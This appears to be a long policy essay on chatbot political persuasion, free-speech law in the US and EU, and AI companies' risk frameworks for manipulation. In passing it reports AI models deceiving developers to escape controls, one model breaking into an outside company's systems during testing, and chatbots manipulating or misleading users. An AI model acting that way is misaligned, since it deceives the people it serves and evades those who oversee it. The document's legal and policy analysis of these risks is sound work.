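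The court did not rule out every duty to assess risk, and that matters just as much for AI. A California privacy law already makes large data businesses publish how many people ask them to delete or correct their information, and the judges called that requirement "a far cry" from the children's law. They added that a duty to measure and disclose some kinds of risk "might not create a problem." They objected to the children's law because the risk it made businesses assess was exposure to speech the state disfavoured. They did not decide whether a narrower assessment, limited to features that prolong use or to the collection of sensitive data, would survive.

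In *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code*, Goldman (2024) expected the ruling to undermine compulsory risk assessments generally, including those for AI. Goldman, a law professor who had filed a brief in the case, regards such assessments as a fashionable tool of censorship. But the court had rejected almost the same prediction, calling the fear for other assessment schemes "misguided" because it objected only to the subject of this assessment.

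When the case returned in 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the whole Act (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). It did so because anyone challenging an entire law must show what all its applications are, and NetChoice had not. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees this decision and a 2025 ruling on social media feeds as an important shift in favour of regulation. Johnson wrote a brief supporting the law, so neither commentator is neutral. The assessment duty itself is still blocked (Loeb & Loeb, *Ninth Circuit Rules Parts of California Age-Appropriate Design Code Are Effective*).

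In the 2026 ruling, the judges also kept the Act's ban on certain uses of "dark patterns" blocked, because companies could not tell clearly enough what it prohibited. California defines dark patterns as interfaces with the substantial effect of "subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", which is nearly a definition of manipulation. A law that banned chatbots from manipulating children to their detriment, without further detail, would invite the same challenge.

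### A duty to report on disinformation

Another California law, AB 587, required less. Large social media companies had to tell the attorney general twice a year whether their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and, after an amendment, drug distribution. They had to provide any definitions they used, describe their policies, and report how many posts they had flagged in each category. The law did not require a company to have any policy or remove any post. A company that left out required information could owe $15,000 per violation per day.

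The lower court applied *Zauderer* and upheld the law, reasoning that a company was only describing policies it already had. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In response to the argument that the law was merely a transparency measure, the judges asked, "transparency into what?" They reasoned that whether a company classes a post about election fraud as misinformation is a political judgement, and that writing that judgement into a policy does not make it commercial speech. Otherwise, they noted, a state could force a company to disclose its managers' party affiliations because some customers would like to know.

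The reports therefore faced strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that they could survive it. The court suggested two milder duties for comparison. One would require a company to say whether it moderates certain categories of content without defining them, and the other would require it to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. The judges declined to say whether either would be constitutional.

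The Ninth Circuit also left undecided the parts of the law that do not name a category, such as the duties to submit the terms of service and to describe how automated moderation works. Two other appeals courts had applied *Zauderer* to more general disclosure duties in Texas and Florida, but the Supreme Court later set those decisions aside on other grounds. The Ninth Circuit thought the Texas and Florida duties were different because they did not single out controversial topics.

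California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the blocked provisions.

The ruling is awkward because a voter might reasonably want to know what a platform or chatbot provider treats as disinformation, and the law let each company choose its own answer. But the attorney general who would read those answers could also sue the companies, and the judges noted that any answer would bring a backlash from someone. The definitions were the least useful part for an assessor anyway, because they don't show how often a company's chatbot gives a false voting date.

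### Numbers and narratives

Two later disputes test the limits of the distinction between facts and opinions. The first is over two California laws on climate reporting. One requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers the activities of others, such as its suppliers and customers. The other law requires companies to report the financial risks that climate change poses to them.

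Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) summarises the appeals court's decision of 9 November 2026. The court found that the state may collect Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions figures, but that the requirements for Scope 3 figures and financial-risk reports probably violate the First Amendment. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that the judges tried at the January hearing to separate standardised factual data from narrative that depends on judgement.

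The financial-risk reports belong on the narrative side. Scope 3 emissions, which come from a company's suppliers and customers, show that a requirement to report a number isn't always safe, because the company has to estimate much of the total from the conduct of people it doesn't control. A developer would face the same problem in measuring a chatbot's effect on its users' opinions.

The second dispute is over California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued, arguing that the law takes trade secrets and compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the judge also saw "a distinct possibility"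 that xAI would eventually win.

xAI wants courts to confine *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this would put many proposed AI transparency laws in doubt. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. If xAI's narrow reading prevails, even a dull technical disclosure could need a much stronger justification.

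### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

When Ben reads the model's argument against the tax, it is not obvious that anyone has spoken. The company trained the model and wrote general instructions for it, but no employee chose the words. Ben typed only the question, and the model itself has no constitutional rights.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida considered whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A mother sued the maker of a role-playing chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment barred the claim. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case proceed. Courthouse News quotes her finding that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Her conclusion was tentative. The Free Speech Center reports that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", and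 that she let the company assert its users' right to receive it. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The free-speech organisation FIRE, on its case page for *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis cursory. The strongest authority against her position is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, and that a state may not alter those choices to achieve what officials consider a better balance of views. A developer's choice of how a model should behave in a political discussion looks similar to a platform's choices about posts.

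But *Moody* does not settle the matter. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still expresses anything once it leaves the choice of posts to an AI system. Her question applies more strongly to a chatbot, because its developer cannot foresee most of what it will write.

*AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI output is speech and that the alternative, letting the government decide what answers AI may give, is plainly worse. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Barthold began with the listener's rights, noting that Americans have a right to read Aristotle even though Aristotle has no First Amendment rights. Barthold then argued that developers also make expressive choices, including how readily a model agrees with its user.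 On that view, a law requiring less sycophancy would regulate expression. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who had spoken earlier, was more cautious, saying that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not.

The listener's right is the best basis for protecting chatbot answers, because it doesn't require anyone to identify an author. It also fits the harm, which falls on the listener. If a state stopped chatbots from arguing against the tax, Ben wouldn't get an argument he had asked for, whatever the company intended.

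Courts have not agreed on an answer in 2026. In August a federal court in San Jose denied several technology companies' motions. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) says the ruling protects blocking speech but not recommending it, and argues that the ruling is badly wrong. If judges applied this distinction to chatbots, a refusal to discuss the tax might get more protection than an answer. In another case, Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a dispute over whether OpenAI can use the First Amendment against a claim that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack.

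Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech matters much less for a duty to assess than for a duty to change the answers, whose legality depends almost entirely on that question. A report is the company's own statement, so requiring one raises the compelled-speech problem even if the answers have no protection.

### Pressure without a law

Officials can also influence speech through threats. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. According to the complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if they helped. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid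 it, but may not use regulatory power to coerce them. To identify coercion, judges look at the official's tone and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the following month, shows how hard it is for speakers to use that principle. Two states and five individuals said that federal officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court rejected their request for an injunction without deciding whether the pressure was lawful, because the plaintiffs could not trace particular removals to particular officials or show that officials were likely to cause more. The platforms had already been moderating such posts before the officials contacted them.

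Chatbot users would find this harder still. If a provider quietly retrained its model to drop the builders' case against the tax, Ben would have to discover the omission and then prove that an official caused it. The provider could sue instead, but it may prefer to stay on good terms with its regulator.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded explanations from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because of reports that chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He called this possible consumer deception, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and no measurement could show it to be false.

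The same month, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The government budget office issued instructions in December 2025 for putting these principles into contracts.

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and the order expresses reluctance to regulate models sold to the private market. Its general principle is worded even-handedly, but its named example of ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. A model slanted against that cause would also breach the principle, but vendors can tell from the example which slant the government is worried about. Because maintaining separate models is expensive, a vendor may adjust the one that everybody uses.

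A second order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. It set up a litigation task force in the Justice Department and directed the Commerce Department to identify laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on lawsuits, federal funding and Congress.

The first lawsuit, filed by xAI in April 2026, challenged a Colorado law requiring safeguards against discrimination by AI systems. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's claim that developers would have to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". The Justice Department moved to join the case on grounds of equal protection rather than speech. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in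 Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appears to be the first time since the December order that the federal government has tried to invalidate a state AI law.

A court paused enforcement, and Colorado legislators turned to a compromise bill that postponed the law until January 2027. According to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the bill also removed the compulsory bias audits and disclosures. So the pressure affected even the duties to assess. xAI's objection to favoring certain views would also apply to a federal contract that rewarded models for avoiding one named ideology.

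### The state laws on frontier models

Two states have passed safety laws for the most capable models, and neither law covers political persuasion. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk" and to report serious incidents. A chatbot that swung a national election with invented budget figures would not meet the law's definition of that risk, which is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

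SB 53 does cover one form of deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk. This rule protects the company's engineers from being misled, but it doesn't protect Ana. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also concerns mass casualties and billion-dollar damage.

The narrow scope makes these laws easier to defend, because a threshold such as fifty deaths does not depend on political opinion. Their disclosure duties can still be challenged, since a company's account of how it assesses catastrophic risk involves a good deal of judgement, and the climate ruling went against compulsory risk reports. A state that added "harm to democratic debate" to the list of harms would make its law much harder to defend in court.

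### The European tests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. Unlike the First Amendment, it also sets the conditions under which a state may interfere with that freedom, and a court checks them in order.

1. **Lawfulness.** The rule must have a basis in law, and the wording must let people foresee what it requires of them.
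2. **A legitimate aim.** The state must pursue an aim on the Convention's list, such as public safety or protecting the rights of others. "Better public debate" is not on the list.
3. **Necessity.** There must be a "pressing social need", and the state must give relevant and sufficient reasons for thinking so.
4. **Proportionality.** The interference must not go further than the aim justifies. Courts usually treat this as part of necessity.

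Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the same freedom against EU institutions, and against member states when they apply EU law. Article 52 sets similar conditions for limiting rights and adds that no limit may destroy the essence of a right.

A law telling providers to reduce "harmful political influence" would have trouble meeting the requirement of lawfulness, since a provider could not foresee whether a good argument against the tax counts as harmful. A law against giving voters a false closing date would fare much better, because the rule is clear and protects their right to vote. The US Supreme Court similarly remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures, though a chatbot's mistake involves no such intent.

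European judges have also recognised the danger of making companies into censors. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a copyright rule that in practice made large platforms screen uploads before publication. It held that this screening limited free expression, even though private companies would carry it out. The court upheld the rule because the legislation contained safeguards, but said that a filter that could not adequately tell lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with the Charter. The reasoning resembles that in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, although the American court asked whether the state could have avoided the problem altogether, while the European court asked whether the safeguards were good enough.

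The larger difference between European and US law is over political balance. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Moldova could revoke a television channel's licence for repeatedly breaking a rule on balanced news coverage. *Moody* rules out that kind of intervention for social media feeds in the United States. European law therefore gives regulators more room to demand political balance from a chatbot, and relies more on them to use that power sparingly. Enforcing balance would require someone to decide how much space an opposing argument deserves, such as the case against a tax.

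### Three duties put through the tests

Suppose a state wants to know how chatbots affect voters, and its legislators draft three possible duties for providers.

A duty to **report a policy on disinformation** would resemble the one in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, but for chatbots instead of platforms. The provider would have to state its view of a contested category, so strict scrutiny would apply in the western states, and the duty would probably fail. It would have a good chance of surviving in Europe, because the interference with speech is slight if the provider may choose any definition, and the EU's platform law already requires companies to explain their content policies. But complying would not require the provider to measure anything, so it could file a perfect policy while its chatbot told Ben the wrong closing date.

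A duty to report measured attitude change on any topic would require the provider to run an experiment with a control group and publish how many points a conversation moved people in each direction. The provider would not have to say whether anyone was right to change their views, so the duty passes the reversal test. California could argue that the result is a fact about a product, like a Scope 1 emissions figure, and that *NetChoice v. Bonta* left room for measuring some risks.

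The provider would have good replies. The report is not an advertisement, and the provider has no commercial reason to write it. The figure depends on choices about topics, wording and participants, and it describes what happens in other people's minds, so it resembles a Scope 3 emissions figure. If officials chose immigration and abortion as the topics, the figure would be hard to call uncontroversial. Strict scrutiny would make the requirement harder still to defend, because a public university could buy access to the chatbot and run the experiment itself without compelling anyone to speak.

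An American court could uphold the duty or strike it down. Legislators could make it more likely to be upheld by having an independent body draw topics at random from a wide list, and by asking companies only for what outsiders can't measure, such as effects recorded in the companies' own logs. European courts would probably uphold the duty if the law defined the method clearly and kept the cost proportionate.

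Under this option, the provider would **publish the method and date of each test**, but no results or opinions. It would state, for example, that in March it tested a named model on 2,000 adults, with a control group and a follow-up after a month. This is the safest of the three options in both systems. It is also the closest to California's training-data summaries, so the xAI appeal is directly relevant to it. A provider could object that its methods are trade secrets, which is a reason to ask for a description rather than the full test materials.

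The safest duty is also the least informative, and a provider that runs no tests would have nothing to publish. The duty still lets outsiders repeat a test and notice when a company stops running one. A legislature might go further and require providers to lower their attitude-change figures. Providers would then have to make their chatbots less convincing, and Ana and Ben would both get weaker arguments because the state had decided that the stronger ones were too persuasive.

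## Defining the harm and the level that calls for action

A state that orders providers to make their chatbots less convincing is defining the harm as changing people's minds. It could instead define the harm as false statements, manipulative techniques, or influence that is hidden or very large in scale. Each definition covers different conversations. To choose between them, an assessor can ask whether applying the definition requires deciding which opinion is right, whether it passes the reversal test, and whether anyone can measure the harm it describes.

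### Four definitions

If the harm is defined as falsehood, the assessor compares a chatbot's statements with a reliable record and counts the errors. This works for the closing date of a vote, but grading a forecast about builders' jobs would require the assessor to settle the dispute over the tax. Counting errors would also miss a chatbot that told Ana ten true things in favour of the tax and left out that she would have to pay it.

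If harm is defined as a change in belief, the assessor runs an experiment and measures how many points people's opinions shift, in either direction. But the total includes harmless changes. If someone wrongly thinks a proposed tax would apply to their only home, a chatbot that shows them the proposal may shift their opinion by thirty points. To exclude such cases, the assessor has to sort good changes of mind from bad ones, which means judging opinions.

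Harm can be defined by technique, meaning how the chatbot argued. Inventing an expert, for example, is objectionable whichever side the expert supports. Measurement is the weak point, because people or other models have to grade the transcripts, and graders disagree and may have political leanings.

Harm can also be defined by scale, meaning how many messages were sent, or by concealment, meaning whether readers knew who was speaking and who was paying. The assessor doesn't have to judge the content but does need account records, since a transcript won't show that a builders' association paid for the reply. Either criterion alone is too broad, because scale would cover every popular chatbot and national campaign, and concealment would cover an anonymous pamphlet.

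| Harm defined by | Must the assessor decide which opinion is right? | Does it pass the reversal test? | Can anyone measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Not for settled facts, but yes for forecasts | Yes, for settled facts | Yes, against a record |
| Changed beliefs | Only if some changes count as bad | Yes, if every change counts | Yes, by experiment |
| Technique | For some techniques | Only if the graders do | Yes, but graders disagree |
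| Scale or concealment | No | Yes | Yes, with account records |

The definition based on scale or concealment is the most neutral in the table, but it is the least informative about whether anyone was harmed. The definition based on technique comes closest to what people object to when they complain about manipulation.

### Process and outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues base their approach on the technique used to influence someone. They distinguish process harm, which comes from how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which comes from the results. In their account, honest argument and manipulation can both cause outcome harm, but only manipulation causes process harm, by damaging the person's autonomy or reasoning.

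Their definition of manipulative output has three parts:

- The text is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
- It is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

Without its last part, the definition would cover nearly all writing. A chatbot that puts its best argument first takes advantage of the extra weight people give to what they read first, but hardly anyone makes a worse decision because of it.

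El-Sayed and colleagues give five reasons for focusing on process harm. A long exchange lets a model influence someone in steps too small to notice. People agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is. Developers can work directly on manipulative techniques, whereas outcomes have many causes. Reducing manipulation should also reduce bad outcomes, since manipulated people make worse choices. Finally, company policies had concentrated on outcomes such as self-harm and mostly neglected process harm.

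For free expression, the wide agreement matters most. Even outside politics, people can't always say in advance which outcome is harmful. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a chatbot that gets people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People disagree much more about whether a town should tax second homes, but supporters and opponents of the tax can agree that a chatbot should not pose as a doctor or council official.

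The agreement weakens as the techniques get more specific. El-Sayed and colleagues rank six mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and manipulative strategies, such as threats, rank highest. Trust-building, human-like presentation and changes to how a choice is laid out are in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest, because tailoring a reason to the listener is part of arguing well. They describe the order as inexact and invite others to contest it.

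Several techniques on their list again require the grader to judge which opinion is right. They describe fearmongering as exaggerating or fabricating dangers, so a grader checking for it in a warning about builders' jobs needs a view on how many jobs are at risk. Scapegoating means unfair blame, so the grader has to know how much of the housing shortage is the fault of second-home owners. Cherry-picking means leaving out relevant facts, and the two sides often disagree about which facts are relevant.

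Graders can recognise other techniques without such a view. For example, they need no knowledge of housing to recognise when a chatbot claims to be human, invents a qualification, or threatens to end the conversation unless the user agrees. Assessors should report these techniques separately from the disputed ones. Politeness and praise appear among the features that build trust, but they should not count by themselves, because a checklist that included them would flag most of what chatbots write.

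### Working the reversal test

A neutral definition can still produce biased results if graders apply it unevenly. Suppose an assessor collects 500 chatbot texts in favour of a tax, and a grader flags 40 as manipulative (8%). The assessor then rewrites every text to oppose the tax, keeping the length, tone and tactics the same, and the same grader flags 70 (14%).

The gap is 6 percentage points. Even a neutral grader would show some gap, because verdicts on borderline texts vary by chance. The standard error estimates the typical size of this chance variation:

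√(0.08 × 0.92 / 500 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 500) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 points

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z of about 3. A neutral grader would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, only about once in 400 tests. The assessor can conclude that this grader is harsher on opponents of the tax.

The formula treats the two sets of texts as unrelated, although each text in one set is paired with a text in the other. McNemar's test uses the pairs by counting only the texts whose verdict changed. If 10 texts lost their flag after the swap and 40 gained one, z is (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10), or about 4.2. This is stronger evidence of bias than the simpler formula gives.

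If half the originals supported the tax and half opposed it, a bias against one side would cancel out when the assessor compared the originals with the rewrites. Rewritten texts may also read awkwardly, and a grader might be reacting to that. To address this, the assessor can start half of the pairs from a text against the tax, then compare all the versions in favour with all the versions against.

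Facts are harder to swap because if a claim such as "Rents fell in the next town after it introduced the tax" is true, its opposite is false, and a grader who checks facts ought to treat the two differently. The texts should therefore be about an invented town, with a fact sheet that gives both sides equally good material, or use errors that favour neither side, such as the wrong closing date.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a grader who never flags anything would pass. The assessor therefore also needs to check whether the grader finds known tactics planted in texts. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a real bias of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. By the simple formula, the assessor would need roughly 3,500 pairs at these flagging rates to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that bias. It is better to set the largest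 tolerable gap beforehand and pass a grader only if the whole margin of error around the measured gap falls within that limit.

### What EU law counts as manipulation

European rules combine several of these definitions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans certain manipulative techniques. A 2023 draft of the ban, which El-Sayed and colleagues quote, set four conditions:

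1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is likely to.

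A case had to meet all four conditions, so the draft required both a technique and an outcome. This protects honest argument, which fails the first condition no matter how many votes it changes. Suppose a campaign's chatbot deliberately tells Ben that voting closed yesterday, so that he stays home. The chatbot has deceived him, changed what he did and deprived him of his vote, and an official can see that this is harmful without asking how he would have voted.

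The draft accepted an unintended effect on behaviour but still required a purposeful technique, so it is harder to apply when nobody planned the manipulation. If a chatbot invents a deadline because its training rewarded replies that got people to act, it is unclear who acted "purposefully". The third condition is hard to prove, because a transcript can't show what Ben would have done otherwise. An experiment can show what similar people would have done on average, which may be enough to assess a system but is weak evidence of what one voter would have done.

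The significant-harm condition is the one an official's politics could influence. A voter who loses their vote suffers the same harm whichever side they support, but an official who counted "voted against affordable housing" as a harm would be enforcing an opinion.

The AI Act also places duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice, describes one way to meet them. Its drafters assumed that these duties would apply to 5 to 15 providers. Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

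The definition of harmful manipulation covers risks from enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". It applies to influence on a large population or on people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. It particularly includes influence through long exchanges and influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect.

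Most of this wording describes ordinary campaigning. A party that uses a model to argue honestly with a million voters targets a large population through persuasion. Only the word "distortion" separates that party from a manipulator, and the Code's glossary doesn't define distortion, manipulation or persuasion. The reference to undetectable influence would help distinguish the two if it limited the definition, but it follows the word "particularly", so it only describes typical cases.

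The glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Unlike the definition that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, this one covers honest mistakes, such as when a chatbot working from an old calendar gives every user the wrong closing date. This makes deception easier to measure, since an assessor only has to count wrong dates, but it groups honest errors with lies, so the two need separate figures.

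Appendix 1.1 of the Code also names freedom of expression and information, along with democratic processes, among the examples of interests at risk that providers must draw on when they look for further risks. But it is not one of the four listed risks. Every signatory must assess whether its model manipulates people, but it must assess whether its safeguards suppress lawful argument only if its own review identifies that as a systemic risk. A provider could correct this imbalance by measuring both manipulation and suppression with the same set of political questions.

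### From identifying a risk to accepting it

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it goes through a cycle of four steps.

1. It **identifies** the risks and writes scenarios for each. One scenario might be a lobby that uses the model to send thousands of voters false warnings, each fitted to its reader.
2. It **analyses** each risk by gathering outside evidence, testing the model, tracing how the harm would come about, and estimating its probability and severity. Monitoring after release feeds into the same analysis.
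3. It decides whether the risk is **acceptable**, with a safety margin for mistakes in the tests and for safeguards that people may get around.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it **mitigates** the risk and starts the cycle again. It may not release the model until the answer changes.

Whether a risk is accepted depends on risk tiers that the company sets for itself. For the four listed risks, the tiers must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For other risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers don't suit those risks.

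Capability tiers suit weapons better than persuasion. Helping a novice make a nerve agent is always dangerous, but a model may use much the same ability to deceive Ben about the tax as to explain it clearly. A tier that measured only this ability would rate an excellent teacher as dangerous. The Code allows companies to add propensities to their tiers, and they need to do so for manipulation. A tier could then require both a large effect on beliefs and frequent deception.

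The choice of mitigation affects speech directly. One example in the European Commission's chapter is training a model to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful responses. Few people would lose anything useful if a model refused to give instructions for a nerve agent, but the same method used against manipulation could leave both Ana and Ben without an answer. The chapter encourages targeted methods that preserve useful abilities, but its example of these comes from biology.

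### Who may evaluate

Appendix 3.5 requires a signatory to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. "Independent" means that the evaluators do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through management, and that it does not control their conclusions. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, and the company must give them adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

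Two exceptions could weaken the rule. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also do without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people have years of experience testing models for manipulation, so companies could often use this exception in good faith.

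The Code requires more of companies after release. They must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings. Companies can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections partly address a problem seen in platform audits, where an auditor that criticises a client may lose the contract.

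The Code doesn't include any check on the evaluators' politics. It recommends hiding information from graders or reporting how often they agree. But a grader can't read an argument about a tax without seeing which side it takes, and two graders who both support the tax may agree perfectly while both are unfair to its opponents. An assessor of manipulation should recruit graders with opposing views, put each of them through the reversal test, and publish the gaps. The same applies if the grader is a language model.

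### OpenAI's threshold, dropped and partly restored

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories the framework tracks. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, and OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model above that level (Fortune, 2025). When OpenAI dropped the category, its models were thus one level below the point at which it would have withheld them.

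The new version tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021.
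- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but did not go through each one. The risks are measurable, at least in experiments. They do badly on severity, because a manipulated election need not kill anyone, and on the last criterion, because public reasoning usually decays slowly and voters get another election. It is arguable whether they are net new, since models make persuasion somewhat cheaper but campaigners could already buy it.

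OpenAI argued that many of these problems need society-wide solutions, such as labels that show where content came from. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. *Fortune* reports that several safety experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others voiced concern.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, calls the argument "entirely unpersuasive". The writer accepts that persuasion partly needs a response from society but denies that this excuses the company. The old framework's top threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model with that ability could lead people into violence or ruin on a large scale, which would meet any definition of severity.

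The critic is right that extreme persuasive power belongs on a list of severe risks. But OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties helps protect free expression, because ordinary political persuasion, such as winning an argument about a tax, would not meet it. If a company lowered the threshold to "distorted public debate", its safety staff would have to decide what undistorted debate looks like before each release. However, the high threshold excludes nearly all epistemic harm.

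Manipulation returned a year later because of European law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its definition differs from the Code's in two ways. It refers to distorting human behaviour, where the Code refers to "behaviour or beliefs", and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. A model that manipulates its own users outside any campaign fits those examples poorly.

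The document has tables of tiers for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. For manipulation it has only a paragraph, which describes OpenAI's approach as exploratory and as favoring monitoring after release over testing before it. This appears to fall short of the Code's requirement for measurable tiers, although the published document is a summary and the regulator receives the full version.

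OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations, because a laboratory test can't show who will use the model or how many fake accounts they will run. It makes less sense for a model that misleads ordinary users. People may not notice the problem after release unless someone measured the model's behavior beforehand, and monitoring also requires the company to look through people's political conversations.

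*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes another revision of the Preparedness Framework, announced in August 2026. OpenAI was responding to one model's hacking ability and to another model breaking into an outside company's systems during testing, neither of which concerned persuasion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update as the framework in force.

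### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google's AI laboratory moved in the opposite direction, adding harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, says a model could pose severe risk if it can manipulate people in conversation well enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts. This must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

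This wording is narrower than the EU Code's because it combines technique, outcome and severity. Requiring a change in behaviour as well as belief protects opinion well, since a model that only persuaded people to favour the tax would not meet that requirement. Comparing the model with a world without generative AI also prevents Google from blaming the model for harm that leaflets and television would have caused anyway.

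The framework doesn't define what makes a capability "manipulative". Its glossary describes the risk as coming from models with "high manipulative capabilities", which is circular. It also doesn't quantify "substantially" or list the high-stakes contexts. Google calls the level exploratory and expects to revise it. Google DeepMind (2026) links the level to a study that measures efficacy and propensity separately. A company with both measurements can distinguish a model that persuades through good arguments from one that uses manipulative tactics.

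Google uses an earlier "alert threshold" to test for manipulation before a model reaches the level that calls for action. When a model crosses the alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to that level. If they judge the model to be far from it and the risk acceptable, their response may include moving the alert threshold. This can be sensible if a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that the people whose model crossed the threshold can change it. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that version 3.1 improves the framework but still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

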